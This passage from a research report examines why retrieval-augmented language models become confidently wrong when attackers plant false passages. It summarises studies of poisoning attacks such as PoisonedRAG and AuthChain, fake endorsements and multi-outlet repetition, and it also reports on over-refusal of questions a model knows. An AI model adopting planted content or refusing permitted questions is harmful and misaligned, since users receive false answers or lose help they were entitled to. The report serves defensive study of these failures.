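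No published study appears to have run this control with token probability or agreement between samples. The closest is a test of stated confidence by Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) in *LLM Microscope*. They took documents that answer questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, and had a language model replace every reference to the right answer with a wrong one, so the true and false versions are about equally explicit. The false version cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 89% to 36%.

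Across four small models from 2023 and 2024, stated confidence was higher with the true version of a document than with the false version for only about 20% of questions. The other 80% includes ties, such as when a model wrote 95 both times. Confidence was higher with the true document than with an irrelevant one for 66% of questions when the model rated an answer it had already given, and for 79% when it gave the rating without answering. Stated confidence was therefore usually lower when a document lacked an answer, but it was usually no higher with a true answer than with a false one.

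Even true passages can raise confidence. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested nine models on multiple-choice medical questions, with and without a passage explaining the right answer. On questions that Microsoft's Phi-3.5 answered correctly, the passage raised the average probability of the chosen option from 0.62 to 0.98, but three unrelated passages were enough to raise it to 0.90. For Llama-2-70B, the explanation raised the probability from 0.42 to 0.54. The probability stayed at 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 0.56 to 0.33 for PMC-LLaMA, a medical model. Stating an answer plainly is therefore a plausible cause of high confidence, but not in every model.

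In *NOVA*, Liu and colleagues gave two models of 8 billion parameters a single passage supporting the right answer, which is a better baseline than ordinary retrieval, then added two passages supporting a wrong one. Average stated confidence hardly changed, without the rise seen when the baseline is ordinary retrieval. Calibration error rose by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other, because the models were about as confident as before but right less often.

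### Models released in 2026

No published study appears to have measured token probability or sample agreement under poisoned retrieval for any language model released in 2026. One study, the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), measures wording and stated confidence. It tested DeepSeek's V4 Flash series on 150 questions about British building guidance. A typical question is about the minimum width of an escape stair.

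Poisoning cut accuracy among the answers given from 89.6% to 68.0%, but the share of answers that used "must" or "shall" without hedging fell only from 62.8% to 58.6%. Some of this confident wording may be copied from the retrieved passages, since building guidance is full of such words and the poisoned passages imitate it.

In a separate run, He asked the model to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The poisoned collection held five planted passages for each of 75 questions and none for the other 75. The mean rating in the table is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

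| | Clean collection | Poisoned collection |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated 5 | 95% | 75% |
| Mean rating | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Share right among answers rated 5 | 91.4% | 61.6% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.104 | 0.309 |
| AUROC | 0.650 | 0.489 |

Confidence fell here, but by far less than accuracy. On the 75 targeted questions alone, the model gave its top rating to 134 answers, of which 11.9% were right. Right answers to these questions tended to get lower ratings than wrong ones (AUROC 0.188). A likely reason is that when the model still gives the right value, it has detected the disagreement between its sources. In the test of wording, 9.4% of the right answers under poisoning mentioned conflicting sources, compared with none when the collection was clean. An operator who sent every answer rated below 5 to a reviewer would tend to hold back the right answers and release the wrong ones.

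He's results also bear on the confound, because building guidance states its values as plainly as the poison does. With both sides explicit, confidence fell slightly instead of rising, but it had little room to rise because 95% of the clean answers already had the top rating. Other recent models leave just as little room. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at 90 or above for all 123 answers in a test without poison, although 17% were wrong. The small drop in He's results may be a response to conflict, because the true guidance stayed in the context beside the planted passages.

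*Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four 2026 decision models on a related task without retrieval. These models choose one of a few actions and return a probability for each without writing out any reasoning. Each of the 1,440 tasks shows a web page with some numbers, a comment and a set of buttons, and the attacker controls only the comment.

The comment came in two false versions. If the task is to decide whether A is greater than B, and the page gives A as 2 and B as 3, one version states that the result has been verified as true. The other states that A denotes −2 and B denotes −3, so the model has to infer the false result. Each table cell gives accuracy followed by mean confidence.

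| Model | Clean page | False result stated | False result left to derive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 95% / 93% | 37% / 83% | 37% / 76% |
| Jev 1.14 | 96% / 95% | 80% / 86% | 27% / 80% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 79% / 77% | 34% / 79% | 45% / 55% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 94% / 90% | 43% / 89% | 40% / 79% |

Confidence fell in seven of the eight poisoned cases and rose slightly in the other. The drop was usually much too small to be useful. When the stated result turned a right decision by Jev 1.13 into a wrong one, the model's confidence was still 0.8 or higher three times out of four.

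All four models were more confident when the comment stated the false result than when they had to derive it. Part of this difference reflects how often the attack worked. Jev 1.14 mostly resisted the stated result, so its 86% confidence figure includes many right answers. But Jev 1.13 was right 37% of the time in both conditions and was still seven points more confident when the result was stated. Both comments are false, so falsehood alone cannot explain that gap. The gap is the best available sign that stating a false result plainly affects confidence, though it comes from arithmetic on a web page.

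These models also answer without first doing the reasoning that might reveal a conflict. On a sample of 48 tasks, Li and colleagues compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, which has the same base model but can reason before it answers. About thirty tokens of reasoning raised accuracy on the poisoned pages from 29% to 83%. They measured accuracy, attack success and speed but not confidence, so it is unknown whether the reasoning model was any less confident in the answers it still got wrong.

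## Why false evidence makes a model surer

Suppose a model gives "Anne Archer" a 5% chance from memory and a 97% chance after reading the edited passage. The 97% may be reasonable given that passage, which names her outright. It measures how clearly the answer follows from the question and the passages. A builder who treats it as the chance that Anne Archer sang the song is also assuming that the passage is true.

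This assumption explains why a model is more confident with a false passage than with none. It doesn't explain why Ren and colleagues measured higher confidence with poisoned passages than with ordinary clean ones. That difference may come from how plainly the poisoned passages state their answers.

### Adding the reliability of the passages

Let r be the chance that the retrieved passages are reliable, judged after seeing what they claim. If they aren't reliable, the best the model can do is ignore them and fall back on memory. The corrected confidence in an answer a is then

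corrected confidence = r × P(a | q, reliable passages) + (1 − r) × P(a | q, memory)

With r = 0.6, the confidence in "Anne Archer" is 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.05, or about 0.60. Using the raw score of 0.97 amounts to setting r to 1. At r = 0.6, a system with a confidence threshold of 0.8 would withhold the answer, and it would give it only if r were about 0.82 or higher.

The correction also limits confidence in true answers. For rare facts, where retrieval is most useful, the model's memory may give the right answer only a 5% chance too, and a genuine passage with r = 0.6 would then also raise it only to 0.60. A single r for the whole collection would limit confidence in true and false answers alike, so the correction only helps if r is lower for poisoned passages than for genuine ones.

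What a passage claims should affect r. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, work out how an ideal reasoner would treat an answer v proposed by an outside source when the alternative is y:

odds of v over y, after = odds before × s/(1 − s) × 1/ν

Here s is how often the source is right, and ν is the chance that it would name v if it were wrong and y were true. Suppose the model's memory gives "Anne Archer" a 5% chance and Tami Lynn the other 95%, so the odds of "Anne Archer" start at 1 to 19, and the source is right 60% of the time. If a mistaken source could equally well have named any of a hundred singers, ν is 0.01 and the chance of "Anne Archer" rises to 89%. If a mistaken source would always name her, because an attacker wrote the text, ν is 1 and the chance rises only to 7%.

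A passage that names a specific answer is normally strong evidence for that answer, because honest mistakes are spread across many different wrong answers. An attacker's passages all give the same wrong answer, so a model that gives them the same weight as ordinary passages will be far too confident in it.

Kawada and Kellis also measured how much weight models give to their earlier beliefs. In arithmetic problems with an outside answer supplied, an ideal reasoner would give its earlier log-odds a full weight of 1. The nine models tested gave them between 0.20 and 0.65. In the song example, weights in that range would turn earlier odds of 19 to 1 against Anne Archer into odds somewhere between 2 to 1 and 7 to 1. The models gave their earlier beliefs even less weight when the outside answer came from a tool than when the same value came from a user. Arithmetic is not factual recall, so the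 exact weights may not carry over to retrieved passages.

### Five passages by one author

Repetition can raise confidence further. Suppose each passage naming Anne Archer has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning that it is four times as likely to appear if she sang the song as if she didn't. If the initial probability that she sang it is 0.05, the odds are 1 to 19. Five independent passages multiply those odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, which gives about 54 to 1, or a probability of 0.98. If one author wrote all five, the last four add no evidence, and the odds are only 4 to 19, or a probability of 0.17. Treating those five passages as independent is called double counting.

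Many real cases lie in between, such as articles by different journalists who relied on some of the same material. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard result that k sources whose errors have correlation ρ provide as much evidence as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. The result holds for normally distributed errors, so the second row of the table is only a rough guide.

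| Who wrote the five passages | Worth in independent passages | Confidence in "Anne Archer" |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent authors | 5 | 0.98 |
| Five authors with errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.35 |
| One honest author | 1 | 0.17 |
| One attacker | 0 | 0.05 |

The last row is lower than the third because an attacker would write the same five passages whether or not Anne Archer sang the song. The passages are therefore not evidence that she did, and a reader who knew their origin would stay at 0.05. PoisonedRAG with five planted passages is such a case, but a reader would see five differently worded texts with nothing to link them.

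### How models treat repeated sources

Several studies from late 2026 tested whether models discount reports that share a source. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave four models reports from invented news outlets containing false claims about invented people, so the models could not rely on memory to judge each claim true or false. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

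| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three worded differently | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three worded differently, with a note that they rewrite one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

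The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and the note had almost no effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, rejected every copied claim when it had the note. But it accepted every false claim in the fourth row, which has different wording and no note and is the condition most like a set of poisoned passages.

Repetition also reduced doubt. When the models could answer "Unsure", phi4 accepted 33% of the claims after one report and answered "Unsure" to the rest. After three copies, it accepted 96%. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. A system that acts only when the model expresses doubt would therefore act less often as an attacker planted more passages.

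However, Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted the claims less often with ten copies than with three, so the number of copies wasn't the only factor. Llama 3.2 also accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet, so it was responding to the variety of outlets. An attacker can supply that variety by publishing under several names.

Splitting a text into several passages can also increase its influence on a model's answer. In Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, four small models read the same 160 words from one source either as a single record or as four. Splitting the text added 10 to 33 percentage points to the probability share of the answer it supported. A long planted document could gain influence in the same way when a RAG system cuts it into chunks and retrieves several.

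Newer models can do better if the prompt states how the reports are related. Shao and colleagues gave models puzzles, each with a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that each issued three reports. The prompt stated which reports shared a source, how often a report was right, and how strongly reports from one source depended on each other. This gave every puzzle an exact correct probability.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of that probability in all but one or two of 2,976 puzzles. When three reports from one source were completely dependent, and so worth a single report, Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.9 independent reports. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, counted them as 3.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna often just repeated the starting probability instead. Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning turned off,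 which may partly explain the gap between the two pairs.

These results show that the best models can avoid double counting, but they may not do so in a RAG system, where the retriever's output doesn't normally show that one person wrote all five passages. Even in the puzzle, Opus and Sol were less exact when the prompt described the dependence in words without giving the numbers. Opus came within 0.001 of the correct probability in 319 of those 998 puzzles, and Sol did in 435.

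A model also doesn't always use the information it has about a source. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, had 13 models choose between two conflicting sources and then swapped the sources' track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but the swap didn't change its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified the more reliable source every time and always switched its choice to that source.

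In the same study, whether reports rested on independent evidence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol may have responded so little because the sources' track records already determined its choices. Track record is a useful guide only if an attacker can't publish through a source that has a good one, for instance by editing a trusted wiki.

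*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tests for the same gap in medicine. It asks a model, in separate calls, whether two reports come from the same clinical trial and whether the second adds independent support. Shao and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that a model that recognises a shared origin does not necessarily take it into account.

Double counting can't fully explain confident wrong answers. CorruptRAG and AuthChain succeed with one planted passage, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of false claims after a single report.

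### Measures that assume trustworthy passages

Some uncertainty measures for RAG are designed on the assumption that the passages are true. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) proposes five axioms for how a good measure should behave when a system adds passages to a question. Each axiom compares the model's closed-book answer with its answer when given the passages.

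| Axiom | Answer after reading | What the passages support | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Positively consistent | Unchanged | The answer | Fall |
| 2. Negatively consistent | Unchanged | They contradict the answer | Rise |
| 3. Positively changed | Changed | The new answer, against the old | Fall |
| 4. Negatively changed | Changed | The old answer, against the new | Rise |
| 5. Neutrally consistent | Unchanged | Neither; they are unrelated | Stay about the same |

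Soudani and colleagues state that the axioms assume the passages are factually correct and don't contradict each other. Under those conditions the axioms are reasonable, because a model that switches to the answer in a correct passage should become surer, and one that sticks to an answer the passage contradicts should become less sure.

A poisoned passage breaks the first assumption and reverses the effect. If the model changes its answer from "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer", the passage supports the new answer and contradicts the old one, so axiom 3 requires uncertainty to fall. If the model keeps "Tami Lynn", axiom 2 requires uncertainty to rise. A measure that met the axioms perfectly would therefore show lower uncertainty when the passage misled the model.

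Soudani and colleagues tested seven existing measures on two small models, Llama-2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, with 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. One of the measures, predictive entropy, samples B responses and averages their negative log-probabilities:

PE = −(1/B) · Σ_b ln P(response_b | input)

The next table gives the average predictive entropy on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. Higher entropy means more uncertainty.

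| Passages given | Llama-2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 1.51 |
| Irrelevant | 1.11 | 0.94 |
| Found by keyword search | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| The right passage | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Every kind of passage lowered the average disagreement between sampled answers, including irrelevant passages that could not help. With Mistral, disagreement fell from 0.48 without passages to 0.05 with irrelevant ones, nearly as low as the 0.03 with the right passage. The model may have been repeating the same refusal or the same wrong answer, since either would count as agreement.

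The effect of irrelevant passages varies more than these averages suggest. On questions where Llama-2 kept its closed-book answer, its predictive entropy barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.91, so the overall drop must come from questions where the answer changed. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence on every confidence measure except sampling. Whether an irrelevant passage makes a model surer therefore depends on the model and on how confidence is measured.

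Cases where ordinary retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one most closely resemble a successful attack. When this happened to Llama-2 on PopQA with passages from a neural retriever, its uncertainty should have risen, but disagreement between its sampled answers fell from 0.32 to 0.12.

To bring the measures into line with the axioms, Soudani and colleagues multiply each uncertainty score U by a correction:

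U′ = [k₄ − k₁·E(a₀, a₁) − k₂·R(c, a₀) − k₃·R(c, a₁)] · U

Here a₀ is the closed-book answer, a₁ is the answer after reading the passages c, E is 1 if the two answers mean the same thing, and R is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the passages support an answer. The best settings for two of the three versions were k₁ = 0.05, k₂ = 0.05, k₃ = 0.90 and k₄ = 1.20. These settings put almost all the weight on a groundedness check, which is whether the passages support the final answer.

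With ordinary retrieval, the correction works. For semantic entropy, a measure that groups samples by meaning, it raised AUROC on PopQA from 0.64 to 0.72. Soudani and colleagues didn't test it on poisoned passages, but the formula shows what would happen if only the edited passage supported an answer:

- If the model adopts "Anne Archer", E and R(c, a₀) are 0 and R(c, a₁) is 1. Uncertainty is multiplied by 1.20 − 0.90 = 0.30.
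- If the model keeps "Tami Lynn", E is 1 and both support scores are 0. Uncertainty is multiplied by 1.20 − 0.05 = 1.15.

If both answers started with equal scores, the true answer would end up looking almost four times as uncertain as the false one. If the context also included the genuine passage and each answer had full support, the multipliers would be 0.25 for "Anne Archer" and 0.20 for "Tami Lynn". The correction would then make the model look surer of either answer, even though its sources disagreed.

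### Relevance, copying and instructions

Retrievers select passages for their similarity to the question, and models may then give that similarity too much weight. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages on contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph supporting each answer and recorded which answer it gave. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model agreed with it.

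They then edited the paragraphs. Adding a sentence that stated which question the text addressed raised the win rate considerably. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a neutral tone either made no difference or lowered it. Across the original paragraphs, similarity to the question correlated strongly with win rate in every model except GPT-4. All five models date from 2023.

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) suggests that doubt also depends on relevance. ChatGPT answered questions from PopQA, with "Uncertain" as an option. It chose "Uncertain" 72% of the time when its only passage was irrelevant and so gave no answer. When it also had one passage that agreed with its memory and one that contradicted it, it chose "Uncertain" only 2.7% of the time, despite the conflicting answers.

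Credibility still has some effect on models, however. An invented endorsement made AuthChain's false documents far more effective, which seems to contradict the finding about references. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. Most models preferred government sources and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and all of them preferred a named source to none.

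The kind of cue may explain the difference. References inside an argument had little effect on Wan and colleagues' models, but plainly stating a claim's source did affect models in the other two studies. An attacker can write both cues, so neither would be a safe basis for r. Schuster and colleagues also found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the models' preference.

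Copying is another possible cause. A model that has begun to write "Anne" can copy "Archer" from the passage, which would raise its token probabilities without any judgement about the source. Kawada and Kellis traced what happens inside models given an outside answer and found that the effect promoting that answer was nine times as large as the effect suppressing the true one. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer in a separate check still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem.

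Simple copying can't explain everything. Xie and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with a random alternative, producing, for example, a text that names London as the capital of the United States but still mentions the Washington Monument. Models often answered from memory instead, and the larger ones did so more often. When ChatGPT wrote a coherent passage supporting the same kind of wrong answer, the models usually accepted it. When two such passages were the only evidence, GPT-4 kept its original answer in 9% of the cases where it chose either that answer or the false one. The models were evidently responding to the passage's coherence, which an attacker can easily produce.

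Instructions may also contribute. Wan and colleagues told their models to use only the supplied text, as many RAG prompts do. Under that instruction, "Anne Archer" is the correct response to the edited passage, and a confidence of 0.97 is reasonable. The system errs afterwards, when it presents an answer drawn from the passage as a fact about the world.

But models don't always need such an instruction to accept false evidence, and they don't always follow it. Yigit-Sert's models gave up many answers they had known, even though their prompt asked for the most reliable information in a conflict. Xie and colleagues told their models to answer from the evidence, but the models still rejected many of the crude edits. None of these three studies varied the instruction while measuring confidence, so they can't show how much of the high confidence comes from the prompt.

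## Why models told or trained to abstain still answer

Builders of RAG systems usually add a line to the prompt telling the model to abstain if the retrieved passages don't contain enough information. This works well when the retriever finds nothing useful. But the edited song passage contains enough information to name a singer, so a model that follows the instruction exactly will still answer "Anne Archer".

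### Enough evidence or true evidence

The instruction makes abstention depend on whether the passages are sufficient, not on whether they are correct. For a question q and passages c, the two conditions are

sufficient(q, c): c supports some answer a to q

correct(q, c): c supports some answer a to q, and a is true

A model can judge only the first from the passages alone.

Setiawan built the GRAB-RAG benchmark around this difference. It pairs each question with different sets of five passages, so any change in how often a model abstains must come from the passages.

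| Condition | The five passages | Sufficient? | Correct? | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | All contain the true answer | Yes | Yes | Answer |
| Degraded | Three contain it, two don't | Yes | Yes | Answer |
| Missing | None contains an answer | No | No | Abstain |
| Misleading | One edited passage, four without an answer | Yes | No | Abstain |

A model that checks only whether the passages contain enough information to answer makes the right decision in the first three rows and the wrong one in the last. The retriever ranked the passages without an answer highly, so they are at least on topic.

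The questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, 500 from each. Setiawan's software could make a clean edit for 532 of them, and only those appear in the misleading condition. In a hand check of 200 edits, 13% made no sense, such as one that replaced an empire with a brewery. Leaving those out slightly raised the share of questions in the misleading condition that the models answered, so they do not explain the results below.

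The test used three small open-weight models: Microsoft's Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model had to state in a fixed format whether it would answer or abstain, so a badly formatted reply could not be mistaken for a refusal.

### What instructions and reasoning achieve

Setiawan compared five policies. The first is an instruction to answer only from the passages, with no mention of abstaining. The second adds the usual instruction to abstain if the passages lack enough information. In the third, the model reasons step by step about whether the passages are sufficient before deciding whether to answer. The last two also use the model's closed-book answer to check either the new answer or the passages.

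The table shows averages over the three models and two sets of questions. "Right answers withheld" is the share of questions on which a policy abstains even though the model answers correctly from supportive passages under the second policy. The second policy therefore scores 0% by definition.

| Policy | Misleading questions answered | Supportive questions answered | Right answers withheld, supportive | Right answers withheld, degraded |
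|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Comparison with closed-book answer | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Entailment check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

When the models were told to abstain and the passages contained no answer, every model answered at most 1% of the questions. One edited passage raised that to 41.6% on average. Of the answers the models then gave, 63% repeated the planted name and 3% were right.

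Results varied widely around the average. Under the same instruction, Llama answered 74% of the misleading questions from Natural Questions, while Phi answered 14% of those from HotpotQA. All three models abstained more often on HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that changing one name there often breaks the link between the facts that a question combines, and that the model detects the inconsistency. If so, a more careful attacker could avoid the inconsistency that leads the models to abstain.

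The instruction can suppress correct answers even when nothing is wrong with the passages. It turned 378 answers based on supportive passages into abstentions, and 173 of those answers had been right.

Reasoning step by step lowered the misleading figure only from 41.6% to 37.8%, and Phi accounts for all of that improvement. On Natural Questions, Phi's rate fell from 43% to 26%, but it also withheld 16% of its right answers. Llama's rate stayed at 74%, and Qwen's fell by one percentage point. One would expect this if the models were reasoning about the question in the prompt, since a model that thinks longer about whether the edited passage names a singer will still conclude that it does.

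Setiawan also reports high calibration errors with misleading passages, but these are weak evidence of how sure the models were of the planted answers. The calculation counts an abstention as correct, even though its confidence is usually low. If a system abstained on every misleading question with a confidence of 0, each case would fall in a bin with a midpoint of 0.05 and an accuracy of 1, giving an ECE of 0.95. The method that compares against closed-book answers had an ECE of 0.948, largely because it abstained so often.

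### Checking the answer against memory

The fourth policy asks the model each question twice, once with the passages and once without. It then applies four rules in order:

1. If the model abstains with the passages, the system abstains.
2. If the model has no closed-book answer, or gives it a confidence below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the answer from the passages.
3. If the two answers share nearly all their words, the system keeps the answer from the passages.
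4. Otherwise, the system abstains.

The next table applies these rules to some invented responses to the song question.

| Closed-book answer | Answer from the passages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tami Lynn, confidence 90 | Anne Archer | Abstains, as it should |
| None | Anne Archer | Gives the false answer |
| Anne Archer, confidence 90 | Anne Archer | Gives the false answer |
| Another singer, confidence 90 | Tami Lynn | Withholds the true answer |

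The system withheld about half of the answers that the model would have got right, and the last row explains most of this loss. The models' closed-book answers were right for only 12% of the 532 questions with a misleading version, but the ones they did give had an average confidence of 91. Confident mistakes from memory therefore often overruled true passages.

Much of the drop to 13.3% also comes from answering less often. Suppose a system followed the instruction to abstain, then withheld more answers at random until it answered supportive questions as rarely as the fourth policy does. It would answer about 15.5% of the misleading questions, based on a calculation for each model and question set. This estimate is rough because the supportive figures cover all 1,000 questions, but it suggests that comparing the two answers does little beyond making the system abstain more often.

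The fifth policy replaces the comparison of answers in rule 3 with an entailment check. A separate model compares each passage with a sentence stating the closed-book answer, and labels the passage as supporting the sentence, contradicting it or neither. The system abstains if any passage contradicts the sentence, and otherwise gives the answer from the passages. Under this policy it answers 14.0% of misleading questions. Withholding the same share of answers at random would leave about 29% answered, so the check does seem to work better than random withholding.

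Some of the check's success may still have little to do with the edited passage. In a separate test on Llama and Natural Questions, Setiawan gave the checker the true answer in place of the model's closed-book answer. With supportive passages, the share of right answers withheld fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, so wrong closed-book answers had caused nearly all of those abstentions. With degraded passages, the check still withheld 58.3% of right answers, probably because the checker labels some passages on the same topic as contradictions even though they contain no answer. The misleading condition has four passages of this kind, and any of them could trigger an abstention.

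The check fails when the model's memory and the planted passage contain the same error. If the model's closed-book answer already names Anne Archer as the singer, the edited passage supports that answer, so the check finds no contradiction and lets the false answer through. Setiawan gives this as the reason Llama gave no right answers on misleading Natural Questions under the entailment check. The model answered 15 questions, and 10 of those answers repeated the planted name.

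Shared errors may not explain all ten. The software picked its replacement names at random, so they would rarely match something the model already believed. The system also gives the planted answer when the model has no closed-book answer, or when the checker finds neither support nor contradiction. Shared errors would be much more likely if an attacker chose a common misconception as the planted answer.

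Setiawan presents both checks as ways to diagnose the failure, not as defences to deploy.

### When the model already knows the answer

The models in GRAB-RAG mostly didn't know the true answer, which might partly explain why they failed to abstain. A model that doesn't know who sang a song has little reason to doubt a passage that names someone. In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) removed this explanation by looking at questions that each model had answered correctly without passages.

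The 959 multiple-choice questions each have five options: the true answer, a particular wrong answer called the lure, two other wrong answers, and "Insufficient information". One question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997. The true answer is $4.25 and the lure is $5.15. The model may see one or two of the following contexts.

| Context | What it gives as Nebraska's minimum wage | True? | Right date? |
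|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | $4.25 on January 1, 1997 | Yes | Yes |
| Out of scope | $5.15 on January 1, 1998 | Yes | No |
| False | $5.15 on January 1, 1997 | No | Yes |

The out-of-scope and false contexts lead to the same wrong answer. A careful reader can reject the out-of-scope context by comparing its date with the question, but nothing in the false context looks wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, first without guidance on how to use the context. They then told the models to use only evidence that applied to the exact question, not to correct that evidence from outside knowledge, and to abstain if it was insufficient or conflicting. The table shows average results for questions the models had answered correctly without context.

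| Context shown | Right | Lure | Abstained | Right, with instruction | Lure, with instruction | Abstained, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% | 15.1% | 77.9% |
| False | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% | 13.9% | 69.4% | 13.2% |
| Out of scope and gold | 98.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 93.8% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| False and gold | 77.1% | 21.0% | 1.7% | 42.3% | 12.6% | 44.5% |

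When given only a false context, the models abandoned a correct answer for the false one in the context three times out of four, and abstained 6.4% of the time. Lack of knowledge is therefore not the main reason models fail to abstain.

The instruction raised abstention from 12% to 78% when the context was out of scope, but only from 6% to 13% when it was false. With false context, a model following the instruction should give the false answer, because the context fits the question and the model isn't allowed to correct it. The common RAG instruction to use only the supplied text has the same effect.

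When the gold context appeared beside the false one, the disagreement was visible and the instruction called for abstention. The abstention rate averaged 44.5% but varied widely between models. Gemma-3-12B abstained 99% of the time and Qwen3-8B 92%, while Llama-3.1-8B abstained only 11% of the time and Qwen3-32B 7%. The instruction also lowered accuracy when models saw only the gold context, from 98.7% to 91.3% over all the questions.

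The order of the contexts also had a large effect. Without the instruction, the models chose the lure 3.9% of the time when the gold context came first and 38.1% when the false one did. The first context was also closest to the question, so we can't tell from this test whether being first or being closest mattered. An attacker whose passage ranks first may benefit in either case.

The 75.4% figure probably overstates how easily models abandon things they know, because with five options, some of the right answers they gave without context were lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues checked this on 200 questions by shuffling the options. When a model had answered a question correctly in the original order, it chose the lure 71.1% of the time, compared with 55.3% when it had answered correctly in all three orders. The rate also varied by type of question, from 37% for one set about places to nearly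 100% for minimum wages, which few models are likely to remember reliably.

### Larger models and models that reason

Models larger than those in GRAB-RAG show the same pattern, at least up to 32 billion parameters. Within the Qwen3 family, the share of known questions on which models gave the lure as their answer when shown only a false context rose from 64% at 8 billion parameters to 71% at 14 billion and 85% at 32 billion. These results give no sign that size solves the problem, but they do not prove that it makes the problem worse, because each model had its own set of known questions.

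*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on a different kind of question, such as how much medicine to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the dog's weight isn't given. The 20 models included GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Size had almost no effect on how often the Llama models abstained when they should have. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They sometimes gave a definite final answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt.

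These questions test whether a model notices missing information, which the GRAB-RAG models did almost perfectly. GRAB-RAG's explicit instruction probably explains much of the difference, since Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a carefully written system prompt increased abstention. Their results don't cover coherent false passages, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

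Reasoning may help newer models more, at least when the context contains a contradiction that they can find. It greatly helped GPT-6 Luna on the web pages with false comments, where the true numbers were on the same page. The edited song passage doesn't include the true fact, so a model would have to remember it to notice the error. The strongest models remember more facts and should catch more errors this way. Neither Setiawan nor Wang and colleagues tested the strongest models, and Wang and colleagues turned off the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models.

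Builders can also write prompts that warn the model of possible falsehoods. Setiawan cites earlier work in which such prompts helped capable models resist PoisonedRAG, though how much they helped depended on how well the model could reason.

### Training a model to refuse

Builders can also train a model to say "I don't know". The training requires examples of when to say it, and those examples determine what the model learns to treat as a reason for doubt.

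Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, started from the opposite failure, which they call over-refusal. In one of their examples, a model can correctly say when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended, but declines to answer after reading a passage about a new bobsleigh event at those Games. They sampled each model's closed-book answers repeatedly to identify the questions it knew, and measured over-refusal as the share of those questions it then refused to answer.

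Qwen2.5-7B answered 40% of the questions correctly from memory, but only 11% when given ten on-topic passages that didn't contain the answer. With those passages, it refused to answer 35.5% of the questions it knew. When one of the ten passages contained the answer, it got 86% right and never refused.

The researchers then trained versions of the model in several ways, including these three:

- R-tuning uses questions without passages. The model learns to say "I don't know" to the ones it had got wrong.
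- Training with unhelpful passages adds passages that lack the answer. The model learns to answer if it knows the answer from memory, and to refuse otherwise.
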